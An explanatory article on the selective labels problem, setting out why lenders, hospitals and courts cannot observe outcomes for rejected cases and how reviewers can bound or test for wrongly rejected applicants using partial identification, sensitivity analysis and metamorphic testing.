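# Finding the errors a decision system cannot observe: wrongly rejected applicants and other missing outcomes

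## Why a wrongly rejected applicant leaves no sign of the error

Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a medical test or release before trial. Most of these institutions find out how a case turned out only if they accepted it. A lender sees whether a borrower repays, but it never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The rejected applicant's file contains an application, a score and a refusal, whether or not the rejection was a mistake.

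Suppose a model scores a lender's 10,000 applicants, and the lender accepts the 4,000 who reach a cut-off. Of those accepted, 3,600 repay and 400 default. Of the 6,000 rejected, 2,000 score just below the cut-off and 4,000 score lower. The lender's break-even repayment rate is 70%, so it loses money on any group of borrowers who repay less often than that. If a repaid loan earns G and a default costs L, the break-even rate is L / (G + L), which is 70% when, for example, a repaid loan earns 3 units and a default costs 7.

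| | Repays | Defaults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Rejected | unknown | unknown | 6,000 |

The lender can calculate from the top row that 90% of its borrowers repay. It can't calculate what share of all creditworthy applicants it accepted, because its records don't show how many of the 6,000 rejected applicants in the bottom row would have repaid. That share could be anywhere from 37.5% (3,600 of 9,600), if all of them would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have.

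Machine learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, and they say data have selective labels when outcomes are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. For example, the lender's data in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) cover 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones, but repayment is known only for the accepted ones. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but nobody has checked, such as a disease in an untested patient, from outcomes that never come into existence, such as repayment of a loan that nobody made. Saying that a rejected applicant "would have repaid" therefore always means that they would have repaid if the lender had accepted them.

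### Three kinds of wrong rejection

A wrong rejection is the rejection of an applicant the lender should have accepted. (Many papers call this a "false negative", but credit papers often count default as the positive class, which makes it a false positive.) "Should have" can mean three different things here.

An outcome error is the rejection of an applicant who would have succeeded, which here means repaying. A policy error is the rejection of a group of applicants whose success rate is above the break-even rate. A processing error is a rejection caused by a fault in the data or in a rule, for example when software reads a blank income field as zero.

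Rejecting an applicant can be an outcome error without being a policy error. Suppose that half of the 4,000 lowest scorers would have repaid. The lender has then made 2,000 outcome errors, but rejecting the group was sound policy, because lending to all of them would have earned 6,000 units on the good loans and lost 14,000 on the bad ones. A lender who knew the group's exact repayment rate, but nothing else about a particular woman in it, would still have turned her down, even if she would have paid every instalment on time. A policy error can also include rejections that are not outcome errors. If 80% of the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off would have repaid, rejecting the group is a policy error, even though 400 of them would have defaulted.

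Whether a lender has made a policy error depends on how applicants are grouped. Those 4,000 low scorers with a 50% repayment rate might include 500 people, say recent immigrants with short credit histories, of whom 90% would repay. The remaining 3,500 would then repay at about 44%. Rejecting all 4,000 is not a policy error when they are treated as one group, but rejecting the 500 clearly is when they are considered separately. A lender's claim that it has made no policy errors therefore means little unless the lender says which groups it examined.

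Any lender that can't predict repayment perfectly will make some outcome errors, so their existence doesn't prove that the system is bad. The lender can confirm such an error for a particular applicant only by giving her the loan. Finding a policy error requires evidence about how a group would have repaid. A tester can find a processing error without waiting for any loans to mature, because the software misread the blank field whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

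### When accepted applicants can stand in for rejected ones

An obvious way for a lender to estimate the missing outcomes is to find accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones on paper and assume that both groups would repay at the same rate. Whether this works depends on why the outcomes are missing and on whether the lender accepted anyone comparable.

Outcomes are missing at random when whether the outcome is missing depends only on recorded characteristics. (The name misleads people. It doesn't mean that the lender rejected applicants by lottery.) A lender that decides by computer, using only the income, debts and credit history in the file, satisfies this condition. Among applicants with identical files, acceptance then carries no further information about repayment:

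P(repays | file, accepted) = P(repays | file, rejected)

Outcomes are missing not at random when their absence also depends on unrecorded information that helps predict the outcome. Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and score, but one tells the loan officer that her employer is about to close. He rejects her and doesn't record why. The other applicant gets the loan and repays it. Anyone who later uses his repayment to estimate her chance of repaying will guess too high. No one can tell from the records alone which condition holds, because checking the equation above requires the rejected applicants' repayment rate, which is missing.

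The other requirement is overlap, which means that every kind of applicant had some chance of being accepted, so that each kind has some observed outcomes. Overlap fails badly in some lending data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. None of the 180,903 applications with a score below 660, which were 46.31% of the total, led to a loan. Nor did any of the 23,097 applications with a missing score. Matching therefore cannot show how a rejected applicant with a score of 620 would have repaid, because LendingClub had no borrower from that year with that score to compare.

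A strict cut-off satisfies missing at random but violates overlap. In the running example, the score alone decides who gets a loan, so nothing unrecorded affects the decision and the outcomes are missing at random. But an applicant one point below the cut-off had no chance of getting a loan, so overlap fails. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where patients are tested only if they show the symptoms that call for it, and such sharp rules leave "holes" in the training data. Removing the loan officer's hunches therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes the occasional exceptions that would have given the lender something to compare.

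When both conditions hold, statisticians can estimate how a different decision rule would have performed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes both to produce single estimates. When the decision-maker, such as a judge, saw information that isn't in the record, the paper's results only narrow the answer to a range. The lender in the example has no overlap, so any repayment rate it quotes for its 6,000 rejected applicants is an extrapolation. That may be reasonable for the 2,000 just below the cut-off, who differ little from the weakest borrowers it accepted, but it's much less reliable for the 4,000 further down.

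### Why retraining does not expose the error

A model that learns from data generally doesn't correct its wrong rejections as more data come in, and the reason can be seen at each stage of building and using the model.

Training comes first. An algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the recorded outcomes. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, write out the usual loss for lending. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model simple, it is

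loss = − Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where p is the predicted chance that an applicant repays, y is 1 if the applicant did repay and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over accepted applicants only. In the running example the sum has 4,000 terms. The 6,000 rejected applicants contribute nothing, because they have no y. Two models that agree about every accepted applicant and disagree wildly about the rejected ones get exactly the same loss, so the data give no reason to prefer the better one.

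Then the lender tests the model, usually on records that it kept out of training. It might set aside 1,000 of its 4,000 borrowers and check the predictions against what they did. This fairly tests how well the model predicts for people the lender accepts, but it leaves out everyone the lender rejected. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites 2023 work by Corbin and colleagues, who found that evaluating a clinical model only on patients with observed outcomes can substantially distort its apparent performance.

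Some datasets make the problem worse by recording an assumed outcome where the real one is missing. Chang and Wiens study medical data in which patients without a test result count as healthy. A lender doing the same would record all 6,000 rejected applicants as defaulters. Its decisions would then look right in 9,600 of 10,000 cases (96%), but 6,000 of those would count as right only because every rejection was assumed to be correct.

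The last step is retraining. The lender uses the model to score new applicants and gives loans to those above the cut-off. The outcomes of those loans become the next training set, which therefore leaves out the cases that could show a rejection to be wrong. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) calls wrong rejections self-reinforcing, because the training set accumulates bias as the model's decisions keep updating it.

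*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how badly this can go wrong. Each applicant's file holds one characteristic, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. Every applicant would repay. The model multiplies x by a weight θ, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum B, and the lender accepts the applicant if the result is zero or more.

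If the lender could see everybody's outcome, the average loss would be 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ). This rises with θ, so training would choose θ = 0 and the lender would accept everyone. But if the lender starts from any θ above zero, it accepts only the applicants with x = +1. All of them repay, and the loss on their records, log(1 + e^−θ), falls as θ rises, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum, B. With B = 3, the model gives accepted applicants a 95% chance of repaying and rejected ones a 5% chance, although both groups would always repay. The model does very well when tested on accepted customers, even though the lender is turning away nine good borrowers in ten.

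The example is artificial. Its model has a single weight and no constant term, so it can't raise its prediction for everyone at once, and a slightly richer model might avoid this problem. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even when the population never changes. They don't show that this happens to ordinary lenders.

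By contrast, the lender eventually finds out about a wrongly accepted applicant, though the loan may take years to go bad. The 400 defaulters in the running example cost the lender money and enter the next training set with the correct label. Pacchiano and colleagues describe false acceptances as self-correcting because, after enough defaults, the model starts to reject similar applicants. Their scoring scheme also shows why the lender's accounts don't reveal wrong rejections. A repaid loan counts as +1, a default as −1 and a rejection as 0, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The lost profit on a good borrower is never recorded as a loss, yet it recurs each time a similar person applies, and the total grows without limit for as long as the model keeps rejecting them.

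### Origins and range of the problem

Psychologists described this problem in human judgment well before anyone applied it to machine learning. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise their 1978 paper on why people stay confident in poor judgment. A selector who trusts his own judgment acts on it, so he can't observe how the opposite choice would have turned out. They ask how anyone is to assess the performance of rejected job applicants. Their formal model showed that good results among the people selected can sustain overconfidence under a wide range of conditions, including a high base rate. If 90% of all 10,000 loan applicants would have repaid, the lender could have chosen its 4,000 borrowers at random and still expected 3,600 of them to repay.

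Einhorn and Hogarth add a complication with the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, which brings in better tips, so his prediction comes true whether or not he had any insight. He could test his judgment by serving some of the supposed good tippers badly and some of the supposed bad ones well, but that might cost him income, and they doubt that most people in his position would do it.

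Occasionally, circumstances lead a selector to admit applicants it had rejected, which lets it see how they do. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, describe how a Texas medical school in 1979 admitted 50 applicants it had at first rejected, who went on to do as well as those it had accepted from the start. This was a small group at one school, but without the late admissions the school would have had no reason to doubt its selection.

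In medicine, a closely related problem is called verification bias: estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for selected patients. Begg and Greenes analysed this problem in 1983. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name "selective labels" to machine learning. It also proposed contraction, a way to compare a model with human decision-makers by using the differences among them.

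Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Over 60% of Americans live in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for such decisions, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Similarly, a hospital that tests only patients who look ill will not learn from the test which of the others were ill. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) has demographic data on every applicant to a firm but hiring and offer outcomes only for those who got an interview. A bank that blocks a card payment as suspected fraud can't observe whether the payment would have turned out to be genuine.

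## Checking what the records can and cannot show

The institution's own files are the easiest place to look for wrong rejections. A reviewer can learn from them why outcomes are missing and whether someone filled the gaps with guesses, and can then calculate which answers the records rule out. The files can't show how a rejected applicant would have turned out.

### How the lender made and stored its decisions

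A reviewer needs to know who or what made each past decision, because this determines which comparisons are possible. If a computer applied a fixed cut-off to the score, only recorded information affected the decision, but the lender has no borrowers who scored below the cut-off. If loan officers decided, some low scorers probably got loans, but the officers may have relied on impressions they never wrote down. A lender can also let an officer override the computer.

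Overrides are especially useful to a reviewer because an officer who approves someone below the cut-off gives the lender an outcome it would otherwise lack. The officer presumably had a reason, though, so that borrower may be a better risk than others with the same score. If the lender logged only final decisions, the reviewer can't tell an override from a routine approval. A usable log records the score, the computer's recommendation, the final decision and the officer's reason for any change. It should also record the date of every change to the model or the cut-off, since a lender that used a lower cut-off two years ago will have lent to people it would reject today.

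A file may lack an outcome even when the applicant was approved. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited an American online lending platform where only 14.7% of the applicants approved for a three-year loan between 2021 and 2023 took the offer. Applicants who turned down a loan were not wrongly rejected, so the records need to code them separately from rejected applicants.

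The reviewer should also check that the lender kept rejected applications, and recorded the same fields for them as for accepted ones. LendingClub's public files include rejected applications but record them differently. *Hidden Tails* uses these files for 53,367 loans issued in 2012 and 337,277 applications rejected that year. The rejected file gives the amount the applicant asked for, but the loan file gives an amount that the credit department may already have reduced. An analyst who missed this might conclude that rejected applicants wanted bigger loans, when part of the difference came from those reductions. Rejected applicants also described the purpose of the loan in their own words, while the loan file uses fixed categories. The rejected file gives the date of application, and the loan file gives the month of funding.

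One way to look for such problems is to train a model to predict which applications led to loans. Researchers usually measure the model's success by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random application that led to a loan above a random one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Hidden Tails* reports an AUC of 0.9944. A figure that high means the lender sorted applicants very sharply, or the two files record things differently, or both. In either case, an accepted applicant who looks like a rejected one on paper is a poor guide to how the rejected one would have done.

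### Missing outcomes stored as negatives

The outcome column needs the same scrutiny. *Hidden Tails* counts a loan as good only if the borrower has paid it off, and leaves out loans that are still running. A lender that counted every loan not yet in default as repaid would make its recent decisions look better than they were.

A worse fault is to store a missing outcome as a negative one, as when medical datasets count untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain why researchers who predict sepsis or hospital infections from laboratory results often do this: a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of patients whom doctors test. Under this practice, the recorded outcome is

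recorded illness = true illness × tested

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An ill patient whom nobody tested gets a 0, exactly like a healthy one.

Chang and colleagues use the term disparate censorship for cases where doctors test different groups at different rates. Suppose that 10% of the patients in each of two groups of 1,000 have an infection. Doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, regardless of who is ill. The records then show 80 infections in the first group and 40 in the second. A model that can distinguish the groups will estimate that patients in the second group face half the risk, and doctors who rely on those estimates will test them even less.

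The difference in testing rates is easy to measure. Chang and colleagues measured it in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, for 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Doctors ordered seven of nine common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays, significantly less often for Black patients. The groups may have differed in how ill they were, so this doesn't prove neglect. Evidence of neglect would be undertesting, which means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) gets closer to measuring this by pairing Black and White emergency patients of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score. Differences in testing between these patients can't come from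 those four characteristics, though they could still come from something the match left out.

Checking whether the model works equally well for both groups isn't enough to detect undertesting. In the simulations in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, when doctors undertested the group at higher risk, the model ranked patients noticeably better in one group than in the other. But when doctors undertested the group at lower risk, the difference in AUC never exceeded 0.01, even as the share of that group's ill patients whom doctors missed approached 100%.

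The fault is easy to spot in a lender's data once someone looks for it. If the file for the running example has 10,000 rows, no blanks in the outcome column and 6,400 defaults, somebody has recorded the 6,000 rejected applicants as defaulters, alongside the 400 real ones. The lender should record each outcome as repaid, defaulted or unknown, and keep the unknowns marked as unknown until someone has a reason to estimate them.

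### What the observed outcomes leave out

Leaving missing outcomes blank doesn't make the recorded ones representative. They can still mislead, as in the verification bias that Begg and Greenes analysed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a quick test flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then give a definitive examination to all 170 flagged patients, but to only one in ten of the other 830, chosen at random. Those 83 people include 2 who are ill. The doctors now know of 82 ill patients, 80 of whom the quick test flagged, so the test seems to catch 98% of cases when it really catches 80%.

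Here a statistician can correct the error by counting each of the 83 patients ten times, because the doctors chose them at random from the 830. If the doctors had examined none of the 830, no correction would be possible and the test would seem to detect every case. A lender with a strict cut-off is in the same position, because all the creditworthy applicants it knows about are people it accepted.

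Selective testing can also reverse a model's ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) shows this for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show up clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), but others may not. Doctors can firmly confirm or rule out the syndrome only by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, and they choose patients for this partly based on symptoms and blood tests that an ECG model isn't given.

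Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, but 50 of them have a form of the disease that the ECG can't detect. Doctors test 45 of these 50 because of their symptoms, along with 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 tested patients, 32% are ill, compared with 0.6% of the 860 untested patients. A model trained on the tested patients will associate a normal ECG with a considerable risk of disease, which is wrong for nearly all the untested patients.

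The researchers found this pattern in records from an American emergency department. They trained three ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass within ten days. The models reached AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients. The 65,854 visits without catheterisation or a stress test had no such label, so the researchers used serious cardiac events over the next 30 days instead. The AUCs for these visits were 0.381 to 0.478, which means that patients the models ranked as riskier tended to have fewer events.

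The models' performance depended heavily on the label used to train them. The researchers also trained models on 14,367 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, where every patient had an examination of the coronary arteries. A model trained to recognise blocked arteries, which often leave clear traces on the ECG, had an AUC of 0.709 among the untested American patients. One trained to recognise unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. Cardiac events are only a rough guide to missed disease, since some missed cases cause no event and some events have other causes. But the unstable angina model also ranked patients the wrong way round for deaths, so the reversal doesn't depend on one definition of an event.

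Reviewers in other fields can copy the check, which was to find an outcome recorded for both tested and untested patients. For a lender, the nearest equivalent is whether rejected applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere.

Even a correctly recorded outcome may partly reflect how lenders treated the borrower. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, studied a rule in American credit scoring that counts several inquiries about a consumer as one if they fall within 14 days. A consumer whose second inquiry comes just after the deadline gets a lower score than one whose second inquiry comes just before it, even if their credit reports are otherwise the same. The extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It had no effect on default among people with clean records, but among people whose reports already showed past problems, it raised default over the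 next two years by 3.2 percentage points. Duarte and Fonseca calculate that for this group at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling, meaning that the low score itself helps cause the default.

This is a reason to distrust some common measures of success. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company aiming for accurate forecasts would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults, but one aiming only to separate defaulters from everyone else would not, because the defaults its scores cause make the separation look better. The AUC measures separation, so a good AUC is not evidence that the scores cause few defaults. In the running example, if low scores caused some of the 400 defaults, the 90% repayment rate understates how often the same borrowers would have repaid with better scores.

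### What follows without assumptions

Once the reviewer knows which outcomes are really missing, simple arithmetic gives the range of possible answers. Let R be the number of the lender's 6,000 rejected applicants who would have repaid. Of those it accepted, 3,600 did repay, so the share of all creditworthy applicants whom it rejected is

R / (3,600 + R)

Because R can be anything from 0 to 6,000, this share lies between 0 and 62.5%, and nothing in the lender's records can narrow that range. The share is 100% minus the share accepted, which was earlier found to lie between 37.5% and 100%.

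Economists call this approach partial identification. It means reporting every answer that is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, where a conventional analysis would add assumptions until only one answer remained. Charles Manski developed it in work from 1989 onwards, on which *Hidden Tails* builds. For the repayment rate among all 10,000 applicants, the calculation is

overall rate = 40% × 90% + 60% × (rate among the rejected)

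The unknown rate can be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 36% and 96%. This range is 60 percentage points wide because the lender rejected 60% of applicants. Unlike a margin of error, it would not shrink with more applicants if the lender still rejected the same share. For the LendingClub applications in *Hidden Tails*, of which 8,644 led to a known default, the same calculation gives a default rate for all applicants between 2.2% and 88.6%.

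The reviewer can then add assumptions or outside evidence one at a time and see how much each one contributes.

| What the reviewer adds | Rejected applicants who would have repaid | Share of creditworthy applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 6,000 | 0 to 62.5% |
| Rejected applicants repay no more often than accepted ones (90%) | 0 to 5,400 | 0 to 60% |
| Also, at least 30% of rejected applicants repaid a loan elsewhere | 1,800 to 5,400 | 33.3% to 60% |

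Assuming that the lender's model is no worse than chance lowers the top of the range by only 2.5 points. The evidence from other lenders narrows the range far more, raising the bottom from 0 to a third. Using that evidence requires assuming that someone who repaid another lender's loan would also have repaid this one, which is less plausible if the other loan was much smaller or cheaper.

If the assumption holds, the lender made at least 1,800 outcome errors. The reviewer still can't say whether rejecting the 6,000 as a group was a policy error, because their repayment rate could be anything from 30% to 90% and the break-even rate is 70%. To decide, the reviewer would need evidence that narrows the range until it lies entirely above or entirely below 70%.

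### How wrong an assumption would have to be

Ranges like these are often too wide to act on, but assuming that rejected applicants behave exactly like similar accepted ones is often unrealistic. In a sensitivity analysis, the reviewer makes the weaker assumption that the two groups differ by no more than a stated amount, then varies that amount to see when the conclusion fails.

*Hidden Tails* states the amount as a limit on odds. A repayment rate of 85% means odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7. The limit, written Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which the odds for cases with missing outcomes may differ from the odds for observed cases with the same recorded characteristics:

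observed odds / Γ ≤ hidden odds ≤ observed odds × Γ

With Γ = 1, the rates are identical and the outcomes are missing at random. Higher values allow for bigger unrecorded differences.

If borrowers just above the lender's cut-off repay 85% of the time, then with Γ = 2 the repayment rate of the 2,000 applicants just below it lies between 73.9% and 91.9%. That whole range is above the break-even rate of 70%, so rejecting them was a policy error. With Γ = 3, the range is 65.4% to 94.4%, so rejecting them may have been correct. The conclusion that it was an error no longer follows once Γ passes about 2.4. A reviewer can ask people who know the business whether the odds of repayment could plausibly differ by that much, but can't determine this from the data, because the right value of Γ depends on the missing outcomes. In this example Γ must also cover the difference in score, since nobody below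 the cut-off has the same score as anyone above it.

*Hidden Tails* aims to certify claims about a model's worst errors. It measures tail risk as the average error on the part of the population that the model predicts worst, such as the worst 5%. If the top of the range for this measure is below an agreed limit, the model meets the limit under every possibility that Γ allows. If one model's whole range lies below another's, the first model has lower tail risk.

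Such comparisons need care because missing outcomes can reverse them. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes for a quarter of its applicants, half of whom repaid. On these records, a model that predicts everyone will repay is wrong half the time, and so is a model that predicts everyone will default. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of the whole population and the second about 87.5%. If none of them would have repaid, the two error rates are swapped.

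Something similar happened with the LendingClub data. *Hidden Tails* compares three models that predict default. Judged on issued loans alone, a model trained to give each default double weight had the lowest tail risk, at 0.661, against 0.795 for a method called gradient boosting and 0.801 for ordinary logistic regression. When the comparison covered all applicants, with Γ = 1, the double-weight model came last at 0.813 and boosting came first at 0.733. Boosting stayed ahead with Γ = 2, but its lead over logistic regression disappeared at about 2.2. (A model that gave everyone a 50% chance of default would score 0.25 and beat all three, so low tail risk alone doesn't make a model useful.)

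These LendingClub figures are weaker than the word "certify" suggests. The method needs observed cases to compare with the hidden ones, and LendingClub had no observed cases with scores below 660. *Hidden Tails* instead uses a model of default fitted to the issued loans, and describes the results as estimates that depend on this extrapolation.

A separate test in the paper uses only the 53,367 issued loans, whose outcomes were known. In each of 20 trials, about 55% of the outcomes were hidden, so that the odds of default were three times as high among hidden cases as among similar visible ones. Pairs of models were then compared at two levels of tail risk, for a total of 120 comparisons. With Γ = 1, the method picked a winner in all 120 and was wrong in 16. With Γ = 3, the correct value, it picked a winner in only 37 and was right every time. The estimated ranges were less reliable. Even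 with the correct Γ, each model's range contained its true tail risk in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, until a further allowance for sampling error raised this to 19 or 20.

Sometimes the missing outcomes exist and someone can find them, as when a hospital's former patients went elsewhere for treatment. *Hidden Tails* gives a rule for choosing which to look up first, based on how uncertain each outcome is and how much it would change the measured error, relative to the cost of finding out. In the test on issued loans, looking up about 16% of the hidden outcomes by this rule removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty for a fixed model and error threshold, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. But a lender can't look up the repayment of a loan it never made, so for rejected applicants the rule helps only where outside evidence exists.

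### What an auditor can say with the lender's own data

An auditor with access to a lender's records can do more than an outsider, but still cannot observe the missing outcomes. Coots and colleagues had unusually good access. The platform gave them data on 79,251 loans from 2019, with monthly repayments, and a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including denied ones. Both included every variable the platform's risk model used, but the platform withheld the risk score. Software made all the decisions, so no loan officer's impressions affected them.

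Their main test compares profits, because a lender that judges risk correctly and prices loans accordingly should earn about the same return on every group. Comparing default rates would be less informative. Even if a lender accepted everyone with a default risk below 10%, one group of borrowers might default more often than another because more of its members were close to the limit.

The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests it charged women too much for the risk they posed. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests it charged Black borrowers too little. Coots and colleagues built a risk model from the platform's variables, without race or gender. The model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, which fits the profit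 figures. The platform had inferred race and gender from names and addresses, so the group figures are approximate.

The audit provides much less evidence about denied applicants. Coots and colleagues predicted that including race and gender in the risk model, which American law forbids, would raise approval rates by about 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by about 3 points for Black applicants. This suggests that the platform turned away some women whom a more accurate model would have accepted. It doesn't show that those women would have repaid, because the audit's risk model was trained only on repayment outcomes for people who got loans.

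Coots and colleagues accept this limit, pointing out that a lender could reject minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and still pass the profit test. They therefore draw conclusions only about the prices borrowers paid, not about whom the platform should have approved.

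## Testing for errors that common sense would catch

A reviewer can recognise some wrong rejections without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid, because the decision is plainly unreasonable. Suppose a lender's file gives a surgeon's income as zero. A loan officer who read it would suspect a mistake and telephone her. A model trained on past loans is fitted to any pattern that brings its predictions closer to the recorded outcomes, whether the pattern reflects how people repay, how the lender treated them or how a clerk filled in a form. Training doesn't check those predictions against what people know about surgeons, so people have to apply that knowledge themselves, by reading what the model has learned or by testing it.

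### The model that counted asthma as a good sign

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate model produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

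Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that when the team asked the doctors about the rule, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Slides by Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

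A hospital that used such a model to decide admissions could have sent these patients home without the care that had made them look safe. The missing outcome was how they would have fared without that care. The records held little evidence of that outcome because hospitals seldom withheld the care.

Accuracy figures couldn't reveal the problem because the patients in the test data had received the same care. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will do better on the hospital's test data than one that predicts 20%, so correcting the error lowers the measured accuracy.

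The researchers decided against using the neural networks. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same false pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one number.

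Their caution looks justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of model, whose parts people can read one at a time, on data from 14,199 of these patients. It again linked asthma to lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care explained these patterns too, but had not confirmed it.

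The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose 500 of the 4,000 borrowers in the running example had high incomes, and the lender gave them much larger loans, which are harder to repay. Of the high earners, 100 defaulted (20%), compared with 300 of the other 3,500 borrowers (9%). A model that isn't given the size of the loan will learn to associate high income with default, and may reject high earners who want small loans. Testing it on borrowers kept out of training would only confirm the pattern, because the high earners among them also had large loans.

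### Testing without knowing the right answer

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and calls the difficulty of making that distinction the test oracle problem. A calculator can serve as the oracle for a program that squares numbers. Repayment can serve as an oracle for a credit model, but only for the 4,000 accepted applicants.

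A system is testable to the extent that people can set up checks that would reveal its faults. *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) calls a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle or if judging its output is too difficult, and says that machine learning applications have this problem. Such programs can still be checked for some errors, so the label is too pessimistic if taken literally. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* recounts Elaine Weyuker's 1980 argument that testers usually work with partial oracles, which rule out some wrong answers without supplying the right one. For example, someone who can't multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in her head still knows that the answer isn't 7,000,000.

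What an auditor can test also depends on access. An auditor who can submit invented applications to a copy of the lender's system, and see the scores as well as the decisions, can find faults that nobody could find from a list of past refusals.

A partial oracle can miss faulty behaviour or raise a false alarm about correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues note that oracles can't, in general, avoid both errors. The tests below need no repayment data, but each relies on an expectation about lending or hiring that may be false.

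### Impossible values and known answers

The simplest tests submit values that can't be right, such as an age of 212 or a job that began before the applicant was born. A system is faulty if it scores such an application instead of requesting a correction. To test how it handles missing values, the tester can submit the same application with the income blank, with an income of zero and with the true income, such as $45,000. If the blank and the zero get the same low score, the software is probably reading blanks as zeros, and any rejection that results is a processing error.

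Strange values aren't always mistakes, though. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that staff hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal. A retired loan applicant living on savings may have no income. Blanks can also be informative. The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients with no reading for urea in the blood, apparently because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. Replacing those blanks with an average reading would have removed that information, although it is only useful while doctors keep deciding whom to test in the same way.

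A tester can also write known-answer applications, whose right result she decides in advance. For example, an application might describe a customer who has repaid three loans on time, has a steady income and no debts, and now wants a smaller loan than before. If the system rejects this customer, the tester can change one detail at a time until it accepts, which helps locate the cause. For a hiring system, she could submit a résumé that meets every requirement in the job advertisement.

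The tester's own answer may be wrong in these tests. A tester may expect a lender to accept a perfect application, but a lender that has received many forged ones may have good reason to distrust it. Cases with known answers also tend to be easy. Passing them is weak evidence that the system is right about the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off, because nobody can say in advance which of them the lender should accept.

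### Changes that should move the score in one direction

A metamorphic test checks how the output changes when the input is changed in a known way, so the tester doesn't need the right answer for either input. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) illustrates this with the equation sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still have a program calculate sin(1.2) and sin(π − 1.2). If the results differ by more than a rounding error, the program is wrong.

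For a loan, the tester might require that a higher income, with all else equal, never lowers the score:

score(higher income, same other details) ≥ score(original application)

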